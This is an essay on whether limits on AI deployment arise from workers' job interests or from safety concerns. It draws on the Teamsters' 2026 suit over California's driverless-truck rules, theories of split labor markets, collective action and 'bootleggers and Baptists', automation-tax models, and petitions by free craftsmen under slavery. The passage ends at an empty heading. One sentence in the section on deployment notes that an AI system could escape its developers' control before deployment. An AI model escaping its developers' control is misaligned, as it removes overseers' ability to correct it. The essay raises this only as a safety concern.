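# Will limits on AI deployment come from workers' self-interest or from concern for safety?

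## The question, its parts and the terms it needs

Limits on AI deployment are laws, contracts and company policies that restrict where or how anyone may use an artificial intelligence system. Workers and their unions ask for such limits to protect jobs and pay from cheaper competition. Safety campaigners, researchers and many ordinary voters ask for them to prevent accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. Both groups often want the same rule, so it is hard to tell whose concern produced it. Labor history gives some reason to look at workers first, because free workers who did not want cheaper rivals helped win many past restrictions on slave, convict, indentured and migrant labor. Limits on AI may come about in the same way. If they do, it matters how long they last and whether they do any good beyond protecting jobs.

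### A lawsuit over driverless trucks

On 5 August 2026 Teamsters California, a union body that represents more than 250,000 people, including truck drivers, sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The union wants a judge to throw out the rules that lifted a ban on self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds in April. Under these rules, a maker of driverless trucks must test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver aboard and then for another 500,000 without one, and must prepare a structured case that they are safe before it applies to run them commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

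The union gives different reasons in different places. In the headline of their press release, the Teamsters (2026) present the suit as a way to protect the public from "driverless truck dangers", and one of their leaders warns of trucks up to 16 times heavier than a robotaxi. Near the end, the same release calls self-driving trucks "an existential threat to the livelihoods" of members. The legal complaint leans on something else again. California requires a full economic study of any major regulation, and the DMV skipped the study by treating this one as minor. Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, reports that the department put the cost at $5.8 million, while the union puts direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year. The costs that the union accuses the DMV of ignoring include what truck companies would spend in California on buildings,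 vehicles, test drivers and technicians. So a union that fears the trucks is arguing in court that they would bring in too much investment to go unstudied. (The complaint also warns that they could eventually wipe out more than 200,000 driving jobs.)

Observers disagree about the Teamsters' opposition to self-driving trucks in California. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, calls the union's case "procedural rather than technological". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sees the lawsuit as plain obstruction of progress (*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it*, 2026). E&E News, in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*, attributes the state's old ban partly to years of union objections about lost jobs.

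A union's arguments cannot show whether it is motivated by jobs or by safety. A union that cared only about jobs would still emphasize danger, because voters respond to it. The press release cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. If the regulation's weakest point were a missing economic study, a union that cared only about safety would still sue over it. Either union would also have targeted heavy trucks, which can do terrible damage in a crash and which many Teamsters drive for a living.

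### Three claims

The idea that workers' self-interest will limit AI contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

1. *Origin.* Limits on AI deployment come mainly from incumbent workers (the people who now hold the jobs that a cheaper rival could take) and only secondarily from concern for safety.
2. *Duration.* Limits that begin this way last only while those workers keep a stake in the job and the power to defend it.
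3. *Effect.* Such limits also help, or at least do not damage, two aims that their backers may not share: keeping AI safe, and AI welfare.

AI welfare means the interests AI systems would have if they could fare well or badly, and the effort to protect those interests. Whether any AI system can fare well or badly is an open question. The comparison with coerced labor (work extracted by force or legal compulsion) still raises the subject, because restrictions on such labor changed the lives of coerced workers as well as the prospects of the free workers who competed with them.

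California's ban on driverless heavy trucks shows why claims about a limit's origin, duration and effect should be judged separately, since someone could be right about the first and wrong about the others. Union objections about jobs were part of the reason for the ban. It lasted about a decade, until a single change of regulation ended it. It could return, because union leaders made driverless trucks a test for the candidates to succeed Governor Gavin Newsom, as *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes. The ban's effect is unclear, because it kept the trucks off California's roads but companies went to other states to develop them.

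### Deployment, and the two kinds of limit

Deployment is putting an AI system to use, and development is building and training it beforehand. California's regulators use "deployment" more narrowly, to mean commercial service after road tests. A limit on one can leave the other almost unaffected. Riquelmy notes that Aurora, one of the companies that California's ban kept out, has since shown that its trucks can drive 1,000 miles without a driver. This gap is serious for safety because thieves can steal a model, or a system can escape its developers' control, before any customer has used it, and a rule about who sits in a truck cab prevents neither. Current workers have less reason to fight over development, since a model still in training has not yet taken anyone's job.

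An interest-driven limit is a restriction whose main backers gain materially from it, by keeping jobs, pay or control over their work. A safety-driven limit is one whose main backers want to prevent harm from AI errors, misuse or loss of human control. A limit can be both, because the first definition depends on what backers gain and the second on what they want. A truck driver, for example, can gain from a rule while sincerely wanting to prevent crashes. It is therefore useful to ask whether the same people would have fought for the rule if it had only protected their jobs, or only improved safety.

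### What a limit can require

A *replacement ban* is a rule that a human must do a given job. In 2025, Oregon's legislature passed a bill that bars AI from using the title "nurse", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. The bill is weaker than a replacement ban because it doesn't require a human to do a nurse's work.

A *human-decision rule* lets AI assist but requires a person to make or approve the decision. The same article describes a California bill that would stop employers from relying primarily on software to fire or discipline people. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wants human review of automated decisions generally and a right for workers to override AI based on their professional judgment.

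A requirement for a safety operator in a self-driving vehicle falls between a human-decision rule and a replacement ban. Formally, the machine drives and the person supervises, which resembles a human-decision rule. But for a taxi company's labor costs, the requirement works like a replacement ban, because the company must still pay one person per vehicle.

*Notice and disclosure* rules make an employer or an agency reveal what it is doing but don't forbid any of it. For example, the AFL-CIO wants workers to get advance notice of job cuts and to know what data their employers collect on them. The study that the Teamsters accuse the DMV of skipping is also a disclosure requirement, although the union is using the accusation to attack the whole regulation.

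A *tax or compensation* rule allows the deployment but taxes the machine's use or pays the people who lose from it. The AFL-CIO's requests for income support for displaced workers and for payment to artists whose work trains AI are examples.

A *moratorium* stops an activity for a time. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that in April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders gathered union leaders to press Congress for a pause on AI data centers while policymakers assess their impact. Because companies both train and run models in data centers, this pause would affect development as well as deployment, which is unusual for a demand with so much union support.

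### Three tests of motive

Nobody can read a union's mind, or a legislature's. Three kinds of observable fact help anyway.

One test is who drafted the rule and who paid for the campaign. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is usually the outside group that proposed it and lobbies for it. In 2023, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept human safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years. The Teamsters sponsored the bill and highway safety advocates supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters' sponsorship suggests that the motive was protecting jobs. But this test is biased toward finding self-interest, because unions employ lawyers and lobbyists, unlike the people who will be on the road during a future crash. Unions will therefore often draft even the rules that the public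 wants for its own reasons.

A rule's scope is another clue to its motive. A rule motivated by safety should cover all dangerous uses and no others, while one motivated by jobs should cover the work of a particular occupation. A 2024 California bill, which Newsom also vetoed, set its threshold at a vehicle weight of 10,000 pounds, which fits either motive. Its successor, Assembly Bill 33, would instead require a human operator for deliveries of commercial goods, which the California Assembly Transportation Committee describes as goods that need transportation for a fee or a commercial purpose. This scope suggests a concern for jobs, because carrying parcels does not make a van more dangerous. The California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2025) also explains the bill as a response to hundreds of driverless vehicle incidents in San Francisco, where most driverless vehicles were robotaxis carrying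 passengers rather than goods. The evidence is only suggestive, since legislators also narrow bills to get them passed, and the Teamsters have demanded human operators in robotaxis elsewhere.

The most telling test of why people back a limit, though also the slowest, is whether they still want it once one of their two reasons, jobs or safety, no longer applies. Minneapolis may supply a case. In September 2026 four members of its city council proposed that every self-driving car carry a licensed "safety monitor", who would have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator and earn at least the minimum wage. They cited both safety and the thousands of gig workers who could lose income. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) discusses the proposal alongside a July study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless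 cars crash at a lower rate than cars with human drivers. That weakens the safety reason but doesn't remove it, since Waymo's cars blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut in 2025, and drivers' unions argue that the cars cannot cope with severe weather or road hazards. The council members' main reason is jobs if they still want paid monitors after the cars overcome these problems, and safety if they still want monitors after the city guarantees the drivers' incomes.

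Assembly Bill 33 contains its own version of this test, since it calls for a later report on how the technology affects both public safety and employment. If legislators may consult both findings before they allow trucks without a human operator, proof that the trucks are safe may not be enough.

### Mixed motives, and why they do not condemn a rule

The tests will rarely isolate one motive, because the two often occur together. When a company takes the driver out of a truck, it eliminates a job and removes the person who could have taken over in an emergency, so people can object on both grounds. Kaiser Permanente nurses in California planned pickets for 1 September 2026 over short staffing and protections around AI in patient care, according to *Kaiser nurses to picket across Bay Area over staffing, AI concerns* (Vinasco, 2026). Having more nurses on a ward creates nursing jobs and plausibly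 also improves care. Coalitions mix motives further, since a union and a consumer group can back the same bill for different reasons, and a politician who needs both will appeal to both. The Massachusetts state senator behind a safety-operator bill said he wanted regulations that "keep people safe and employed", and he may well have meant it.

A selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad either. A rule requiring a human driver may prevent crashes even if drivers support it only to keep their jobs. But if driverless cars do crash less, a rule that delays them could lead to more deaths, even if its backers sincerely care about safety. The better objections to labor-driven limits concern their effects. In a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, argued that union efforts to limit AI would slow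 the growth of wages and the economy. He pointed to elevator operators as a job that societies did well to lose. Evidence about the economic effects of such limits could test his argument.

Motive still matters because it helps predict what happens next. People who want a limit to protect their jobs might give it up in exchange for severance pay and retraining, even if the danger remains. They might also defend it long after the danger has gone. People who want it for safety should support it until the danger has gone and then let it go.

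### Why the question is live

For most of AI's history, machines could do too little paid work for this question to matter much. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct measure of when that changes. It uses 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers, in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200; the largest took more than 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the human did. Trained evaluators compare the two products and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, at least as good as the human's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's version passes.

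In October 2025 the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or one project in forty. The best rate had risen to 41.3% by 9 November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That figure comes from the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 17.9% for the model's immediate predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

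The index covers work that freelancers do alone at a computer, for clients they may never meet. Few of these freelancers have a union that could draft a bill. The index leaves out physical labor and projects that require dealing with people, so we can learn little from it about truck driving or nursing, where unions are already fighting for limits on AI.

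## Theory: when workers restrict a cheaper rival

Truck drivers and freelance designers both face the threat of a rival that does their work for less. Social scientists have several theories about how workers respond to such a threat and when they succeed in restricting the rival. Most of these theories are about human rivals, so part of the question is how much of them still applies when the rival is a machine.

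### The split labor market

In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism* (1972), the sociologist Edna Bonacich traced much of the hostility between ethnic groups to the price of labor. In a split labor market, two groups of workers cost employers very different amounts for the same work. This creates a conflict between three parties. Employers want to replace the more expensive workers with cheaper ones, the more expensive workers want to keep their jobs and pay, and the cheaper workers want the work.

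Bonacich argued that the price of labor depends on the resources and motives that groups bring to a labor market, not on race or ethnicity themselves, though those differences often line up with ethnicity. *Split labor market theory* (Brown, 2025) explains that people who are poor and have little political protection accept low wages and long hours because their alternatives are worse. Migrants who plan to stay only a short time may also resist joining a union. The price of labor includes the costs of recruitment, training and benefits, and reflects how likely a worker is to unionize, so one worker can be cheaper than another at the same hourly wage.

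Higher-paid workers can respond to a cheaper group in three ways. *Exclusion* keeps the cheaper group out. White workers in the United States tried this when they campaigned against Chinese immigration in the 1870s and 1880s. *Caste* lets the cheaper group in but confines it to worse jobs, as many American unions did in the 1930s when they kept Black workers from the South in unskilled positions. *Equalization* raises the cost of hiring the cheaper group, through law or union membership, until employers gain nothing by switching to it. Bonacich credited the New Deal labor laws of the 1930s with some equalization.

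Which response higher-paid workers choose depends largely on where the cheaper workers are and how much power the higher-paid workers have. Exclusion is easiest before the cheaper workers arrive, because a government can close a border more easily than it can expel a workforce. Once they have arrived and employers depend on them, caste is more practical. Equalization requires enough power to make every employer pay the same price for labor. It is the only response that offers the cheaper workers anything, although some of them will lose their jobs if employers hired them only because they were cheap.

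Limits on AI come in the same three forms. A ban on replacing workers with AI is exclusion. A rule that reserves decisions for people resembles caste, because it admits AI only as an assistant. A tax on AI use is a kind of equalization. Bonacich's theory therefore gives a decent account of what threatened workers will ask for, but whether they get it depends on politics.

### Why 1,000 workers can beat 10 million customers

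The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes often defeat large groups with small ones. A favorable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. This temptation grows with the size of the group.

Suppose a new machine would cost 1,000 workers $20,000 a year each and save 10 million customers $5 a year each. The workers would lose $20 million a year and the customers would gain $50 million, so the public would be $30 million a year better off. A campaign to ban the machine costs $2 million, or $2,000 per worker, which is a tenth of what each would lose in the first year. The customers could match that spending for 20 cents each, but almost nobody will study a bill and call a legislator to save $5. The ban may pass because only the workers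 lobby.

Olson recognized that workers also have a reason to leave the campaign to others. If one worker's $2,000 contribution raises the chance of victory by a thousandth, it is worth only $20 to her. Unions get around this by collecting dues from everyone and spending some of the money on lobbying. Olson's logic therefore predicts limits where threatened workers are already organized, which may not be where they lose the most.

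The example also assumes that competition passes the whole saving on to customers. If a single company kept $10 million of it, that company would be willing to spend $2 million to match the union's campaign, and it wouldn't need anyone else to contribute.

If general-purpose AI spreads the same $20 million loss over a million workers in hundreds of occupations, each loses $20. No union represents them all, and few would bother to fight. The losers are then as scattered as the customers, and the only concentrated interests are the companies that sell AI or use it heavily. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives some reason to expect losses this widespread, citing an estimate that about 80% of American workers hold jobs with tasks that language models could automate. On Olson's logic, we should expect few general limits on AI, and narrow ones for occupations that already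 had strong unions, such as trucking and nursing.

But losses from AI could be large as well as widespread. If 20 million people each lost $20,000, they could vote on the issue without first building a lobby, and an ambitious politician would have a strong reason to organize them. Olson's theory explains quiet lobbying much better than elections, and it doesn't specify how much displacement would move the fight from lobbying to elections.

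### Bootleggers, Baptists and the details of a rule

A union that lobbies still needs an argument that appeals to people outside it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described the resulting alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Yandle wrote that industry and labor both want regulators to protect them from competition and technological change.

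The theory predicts what form rules will take. Bootleggers want less competition and just as many customers, so they would oppose a law against *drinking* on Sundays, even though it serves the Baptists' purpose better than a law against selling. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle listed other signs of an alliance: rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result, stricter standards for newcomers, and exemptions for whatever already exists. His favorite case was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, including those that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States and most environmental groups celebrated.

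Yandle's theory implies that a labor-driven rule on AI will require a person to be present, whereas a safety-driven rule would set a maximum rate of crashes or errors for humans and machines alike. It also implies that the labor-driven rule will tend to exempt automation that workers already work alongside. California's Assembly Bill 33, which calls for a human operator for commercial deliveries, fits the first prediction.

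The test can mislead, though. As Yandle himself pointed out, regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce and leave fewer chances to make a mistake. An inspector can easily see whether there is a person in the cab, but the rate of rare disasters is very hard to measure before they happen. A nervous regulator might therefore require a human operator even if no union asked for one.

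Yandle also argued that regulation lasts when both groups want it, partly because the Baptists monitor enforcement for the bootleggers. In 1983 he listed what can upset this arrangement: new technology, population shifts, unexpected changes in costs, and new information about what a rule costs the public. New technology and new information seem especially threatening to limits on AI, since AI is improving quickly and every year of driverless cars produces more crash data. The moral argument for limits may also need replacing when the administration changes. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an economist's review of the theory in light of experience under several administrations, found that these alliances are everywhere but that the winning moral argument varies a great deal with who is in office.

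### Why not take the money?

In the example of the 1,000 workers, a levy of $2.50 on each customer would raise $25 million, enough to pay the workers more than they would lose and still leave every customer better off. It is therefore puzzling that workers powerful enough to win a ban would want one instead of allowing the machine and taking a share of the gains.

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the people most likely to block a new technology are those who have political power and expect the technology to take it away. People without power cannot block it, and people whose power is secure have no need to, because they can tax it. Those who lose only money have rarely managed to stop a technology. The Luddites, skilled weavers who lost their work to machines, famously tried and failed.

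Their model has a ruler who also owns a monopoly. While in power, the ruler collects *T* from the citizens. The old technology earns the ruler a profit of *P*, and a rival's better technology would yield *R* in taxes. Blocking the rival costs *C*. The ruler keeps power with probability *q* after blocking and *s* after letting the rival in. Blocking pays if

(*q* − *s*)*T* + *P* − *sR* > *C*.

With the invented values *T* = 100, *P* = 20, *R* = 30 and *C* = 5, the left side is 20 − 30 = −10 if the ruler is certain to keep power either way, so the ruler does better to admit the rival and tax it. If admitting the rival cuts the chance of keeping power from 0.9 to 0.5, the left side is 40 + 20 − 15 = 45, so the ruler blocks the rival.

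Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Russian Empire had 501 km. Landowners in all three places stood to lose economically from industry. In Britain and Germany they expected to stay in power and allowed industry to develop. In Russia and Austria-Hungary they saw it as a threat to their rule and obstructed it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and a handful of countries is weak evidence for it.

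A union is in a similar position to the Russian landowners. Its power rests on its members' ability to stop work, so a machine that replaces them also ends the threat of a strike. A levy that the union negotiates today is safe only as long as someone can defend it, and in ten years there may be no drivers left to do so. So a union may sensibly refuse a generous deal, or insist on the money up front. Unlike the landowners, though, a union doesn't rule. It must persuade legislators, who don't lose their seats just because truck drivers lose their jobs. The theory therefore predicts successful blocking mainly where politicians depend on the threatened workers for votes, money or volunteers.

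### When slowing automation helps everyone

In the theory so far, restrictions benefit workers at the public's expense. Some economists disagree and argue that, without restrictions, companies will automate more than is good even for companies.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a sector in which displaced workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, but other firms bear most of the lost sales.

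To illustrate their formulas, suppose there are seven identical firms, and that a task costs $100 with a human and $30 with AI, a saving of $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task then costs the sector $35 in sales (half of the $70 in income that workers don't recover), of which the firm responsible bears only $5. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI, at a rate *k*, so every firm automates a share (70 − 5)/*k* of its tasks. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would choose (70 − 35)/*k*, slightly more than half as much, and all of them would earn higher profits. Promises of restraint wouldn't achieve this, because each firm does better by automating more, whatever the others do. A tax of $30 per automated task would fix the problem. Bargaining between a firm and its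 own workers would reduce the problem but not eliminate it, because lost sales also fall on firms outside the negotiation.

This is a real argument for slowing automation, but a poor one for a replacement ban. In the example, the firms' joint interest is served by about half as much automation, and zero would be best for them only if AI saved less than $35 per task. That becomes less likely as AI gets cheaper. (A government that cares about workers' income as well as profits would allow less automation, and with enough weight on workers it would allow none.)

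The result also depends heavily on how displaced workers fare. If they end up in better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too little. The basic model has one sector and one period, and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some, the problem shrinks. They also measure welfare by money income, which understates what people gain when AI raises output and lowers prices. They present the trap as a vulnerability, and accept that displacement has not yet happened at the scale that would reveal it.

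In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a policy that limits automation can be temporary. Firms with human teams do better work and keep more of each dollar of sales, but they must pay the team in bad times as well as good. The model has two self-sustaining outcomes. If every firm keeps its team, local wages support enough spending to pay for all the teams, but if every firm automates, spending falls and no firm can afford to rebuild its team alone. A payment from automated firms to firms with teams can move a region back to the better outcome, and it can stop once the teams have returned. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, the tax has to continue until displaced workers recover their income. Which model is closer to the truth depends on how much human teams add to the work, which neither paper measures.

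Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, start from inequality and arrive at a much smaller correction. If a government could tax each type of worker differently, it should leave robots untaxed and compensate the losers directly. Real governments tax income, and two people with the same income pay the same tax whether or not a robot competes with them. A tax on robots then helps somewhat by raising the relative wages of workers whom robots hurt. The best size for the tax depends on how much robots have changed wages at different income levels, which Costinot and Werning take from existing US estimates.

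Costinot and Werning's April 2022 draft puts the best tax on robots at between 3.78% and 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the published version gives a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot has a smaller effect on wages. In an earlier version, Costinot and Werning concluded that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only imprecise tools such as this tax.

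The two proposed taxes differ greatly in size. A 3.7% tax would add $1.11 to an AI task that costs $30, which would protect hardly anyone whose labor costs $100. The tax in the seven-firm example would double the price of AI. Much of the disagreement comes from the assumption about demand. Costinot and Werning assume that markets clear, so layoffs in their model never leave firms short of customers. Their wage data also come from industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, and AI may affect quite different workers. Both papers favor raising the price of automation over banning it. Neither analysis includes accidents, so a dangerous machine could justify a stricter limit for reasons unrelated to wages.

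### Where AI differs from a cheaper worker

The supply of cheaper workers is limited, so as employers hire more of them, their wages tend to rise and the gap with incumbent workers' wages narrows. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) assumes no such limit for AI. In its model, a country's workforce is fixed, but its firms can rent as much capital as they like at a world price they do not affect, so the cost gap between AI and human workers remains until human wages fall. This overstates the supply of AI in the short run, because chips and electricity are scarce, but a company can still add copies of an AI system far faster than a country can add workers. AI therefore threatens incumbent workers more than cheaper workers do, which gives them a stronger motive to restrict it.

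Limits on AI are also harder to enforce than limits on migration, because a company can send office work to a place where the rule doesn't apply. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn of a similar problem with a tax that only one country adopts. Limits should be easier to enforce for work that has to happen in a particular place, such as driving a truck through California or looking after a patient.

Ownership changes the politics even more. Lower-paid workers may gain and join the union when higher-paid workers raise their wages, but raising the price of AI sends the money to a government or a supplier and brings in no new members. A few rich companies replace Bonacich's third party, a poor and politically weak group of workers, and Olson expected small groups with a large stake, like these companies, to win.

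Threatened workers will find political support more easily in some countries than in others. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) models an economy where the lasting surplus from AI leaves the country as license fees to foreign owners. Taxes on robots or computing power largely miss this surplus, but a levy collected where the income arises can reach it. The government of a country that imports its AI therefore has its own reason to side with threatened workers, at least on taxes. In a country that is home to the AI companies, the same surplus adds to national income, so workers have a harder case to make.

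Finally, threatened workers can use AI themselves. An accountant can pay a small fee for the system that may replace her and do more work with it in the meantime. This splits the workers, whom Bonacich treated as one side of the conflict. In the model of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises the labor income of high-skilled workers and lowers that of low-skilled ones. A similar split could occur within a profession, where a senior lawyer who checks an AI system's drafts gains and the junior who used to write them loses. Parents have similarly mixed interests in Doepke and Zilibotti's model of child labor laws, because they compete with working children but also live on the children's wages.

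Workers who profit from AI have no reason to want it banned. They want it to remain their assistant, so they favor rules requiring human decisions that keep the final say and the fee with them. Bans on replacing workers with AI should appeal more to people who would have no work left, such as truck drivers facing self-driving trucks.

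## Free workers and the end of slavery

Slavery is a good case for testing these theories, because a free craftsman had a financial reason to oppose it and everyone had a moral one. Most of the evidence about which reason counted comes from letters, petitions and speeches. These are reliable records of what people asked for and when, but much less reliable about why, since people misreport their own motives and can only guess at other people's. Speakers also choose arguments to suit their audience. Santin (2014), who analyzed the parliamentary debates on Britain's slave trade, suggests that a ban passed once abolitionist members deliberately added more economic arguments to their moral campaign. Someone who read only the later speeches might wrongly conclude that these members' motives were mainly economic.

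Petitioners' requests are better evidence of their motives than the reasons they give, because they will have to live with the result if a request is granted. A craftsman who objected to slavery itself would ask the legislature to free the slaves, while one who objected only to the competition would be content if the slaves worked somewhere else.

### John Adams and the "real Cause"

One of the bluntest statements of the self-interest theory comes from John Adams, who was vice president in 1795. In January of that year St. George Tucker, a Virginia judge, wrote to Jeremy Belknap, a Boston clergyman and historian, to ask how Massachusetts had ended slavery. In the letter, *St. George Tucker to Jeremy Belknap*, he said he hoped to find a method Virginia could copy, and he enclosed eleven questions. Belknap sent them to some forty men, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Queries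 respecting slavery in Massachusetts with answers*.

In *John Adams to Jeremy Belknap, 21 March 1795*, Adams allowed that moral arguments might have had some weight, but he wrote that "the real Cause" of abolition was the growing number of white laborers, who would no longer let the rich employ Black rivals at their expense. He believed that if the law had let gentlemen keep slaves, the common white people would have killed the slaves, and perhaps the masters too. He also wrote that white workers' "Scoffs & Insults" made enslaved people so discontented that they became useless to their masters, until ending slavery was in the masters' own financial interest.

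Adams was not especially well placed to know. He told Belknap that he had never given the subject much attention and was writing in haste. He had worked on several freedom suits as a lawyer before the Revolution, but he was a diplomat in Europe between 1781 and 1783, when the state's courts turned against slavery. His explanation also fits the timing badly. The white population had been growing for a century and a half, but slavery lost its legal standing within three years of the 1780 state constitution, which Adams had largely drafted.

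He also gave some evidence against his own theory. In the suits he remembered, lawyers argued from the rights of mankind, and juries "always found them free". The jurors may have believed in those rights, or disliked competition from slaves, or both. But a verdict of freedom turned a slave into a wage earner who could still compete for work, which in Bonacich's terms is closer to equalization than to exclusion.

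Belknap, who had Adams's letter when he compiled his own answer for Tucker, credited public opinion with ending slavery. He traced the change to the 1760s and 1770s, when writers began to point out that the colonists were demanding liberty while denying it to others. This doesn't quite contradict Adams, since public opinion included the opinions of laborers, and the writers appealed to interest as well as morality. According to Digital Commonwealth's *Letter from Nathaniel Appleton to Jeremy Belknap, 26 February 1795*, Appleton, a Boston merchant who also answered Belknap, had argued in 1767 that the slave trade was contrary to humanity, Christianity and "the interest of the province".

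Both men could have said more about enslaved people, who had the greatest interest in ending slavery. In 1781 Elizabeth Freeman sued her owner for her freedom. Her lawyer argued that slavery was illegal under the new constitution, which declared all men "born free and equal", and the jury agreed. Quock Walker, whose owner had beaten him severely for running away, also won his freedom that year. In 1783, when the state prosecuted Walker's owner for assault, Chief Justice William Cushing told the jury that slavery was unconstitutional. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *The Legal End of Slavery in Massachusetts* describes one verdict that qualifies Adams's "always". A jury awarded Walker's owner £25 from the two brothers who had sheltered Walker, although the brothers won on appeal.

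The legislature never passed an abolition law. Ahern (2021) credits further freedom suits and growing grassroots support with ending the practice by 1790, though some owners kept people on as indentured servants. Moore, in *Notes on the History of Slavery in Massachusetts*, repeats a story about that year's census. When a householder admitted to owning a slave, the marshal asked whether he meant to be "singular", since nobody else had reported one, and the householder withdrew the claim. Massachusetts duly appeared in the first federal census without any slaves. The count was 469,326 white people and 6,001 others, including Native Americans, so by then most white laborers can have had little to fear from Black competition. (Adams could have replied that white hostility was the reason so few Black workers were left.)

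White hostility probably made slavery easier to give up, and Adams's letter is decent evidence of that, though weak evidence that hostility was the main cause. The hostility also had a different target from the lawsuits. In 1788, five years after Cushing's instruction, the legislature restricted which people of color could live in the state. The law stayed on the books until 1834, although a legislative committee believed nobody had ever enforced it.

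### Craftsmen who wanted slaves kept in the fields

If competition alone could turn free workers against slavery, it should have done so in Southern towns, where slaves worked as carpenters, bricklayers and blacksmiths. White craftsmen there did object to the competition. According to *Black and White all Mixed Together*, an article on the antiques site Incollect, South Carolina responded as early as 1764 by allowing craftsmen to teach slaves a trade only if they employed one white apprentice or journeyman for every two slaves.

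The petitioners understood why their competitors could charge less. Some owners let skilled slaves find their own customers in return for a regular payment. Seventy-one white working men in Columbia, South Carolina, complained that such a slave could live more cheaply than they could and therefore charge less than a white journeyman with a family to support (summarized in the Digital Library on American Slavery's *Petition #11381905*). Around 1831, petitioners from St. Helena Parish made a similar complaint about free Black craftsmen. They explained that such a man often had a wife and children in slavery, so he could live rent-free on their owner's premises and had only himself to feed and clothe. This is very close to Bonacich's account of why one group's labor costs less than another's, except that here slavery provided the subsidy.

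*The Black Worker to 1869*, a collection of documents, contains the St. Helena petition and several other protests by white mechanics, as skilled manual workers then called themselves. None of these mechanics asked for emancipation. The St. Helena petitioners wanted free Black people removed from the state. According to an 1850 newspaper item reprinted in *Competition?* (Henderson, 2013), mechanics in Washington, North Carolina, wanted the legislature to expel free Black people or to tax them and use the money to send them to Africa. In 1861 mechanics in Marshall, Texas, asked for a law against competition from Black mechanics, whose place, they wrote, was in the corn and cotton fields.

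Between 400 and 500 mechanics met in Atlanta in 1851 and resolved that nobody should teach Black people a trade. They also unanimously declared their devotion to slavery. They argued that a few Black mechanics did more damage to slavery than all the abolitionists, because skilled slaves learned to read, earned money and helped others escape. Some of this was surely tactical, since a Georgia legislature would have ignored anyone who sounded like an abolitionist. But the mechanics described themselves as slaveholders, and they requested a racial caste system that would leave slavery in place.

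Some petitioners argued mainly from safety. In 1822, after the authorities in Charleston uncovered a planned slave uprising, a group of citizens asked the legislature to limit the number of slaves whom owners could hire out and to reserve most skilled trades for white people. They argued that slaves who controlled their own evenings could meet and plot, and that nearly all of the conspirators had been mechanics or had worked for hire. They expected white laborers from Europe and the North to fill the jobs. White craftsmen would have gained from the rule whether or not anyone had planned an uprising, and fear of revolt alone might have led slaveholders to support it. The case fits Yandle's alliance of Bootleggers and Baptists, though the petitioners' frightening idea of public safety was to keep enslaved people from rebelling.

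South Carolina outlawed self-hire in 1822, but owners profited from the practice and it continued. In the Digital Library on American Slavery's *Petition #11382813*, 111 Charleston mechanics asked the legislature to make the statute effective because Black workmen were taking over almost every trade. According to the same library's *Petition #11382010*, the legislature had rejected outright a request from 86 Columbia mechanics for heavy penalties. Hill's *To Repress This Evil* describes white workingmen petitioning more and more often as the laws kept failing them. A New Orleans newspaper explained in 1858 that the obstacle was that a slave with a trade was worth more, and his owner had a right to the difference.

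Slaveholders did worry that these workers might one day agree with Adams's laborers. In 1849 Christopher Memminger, a Charleston lawyer who later ran the Confederate treasury, warned a fellow slaveholder against replacing Black mechanics with white ones. He wrote that the newcomers would soon become "hot Abolitionists" and that every one of them would have a vote. The petitions suggest that he was wrong, or at least premature, about the white mechanics already living in the South.

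### Free soil for white settlers

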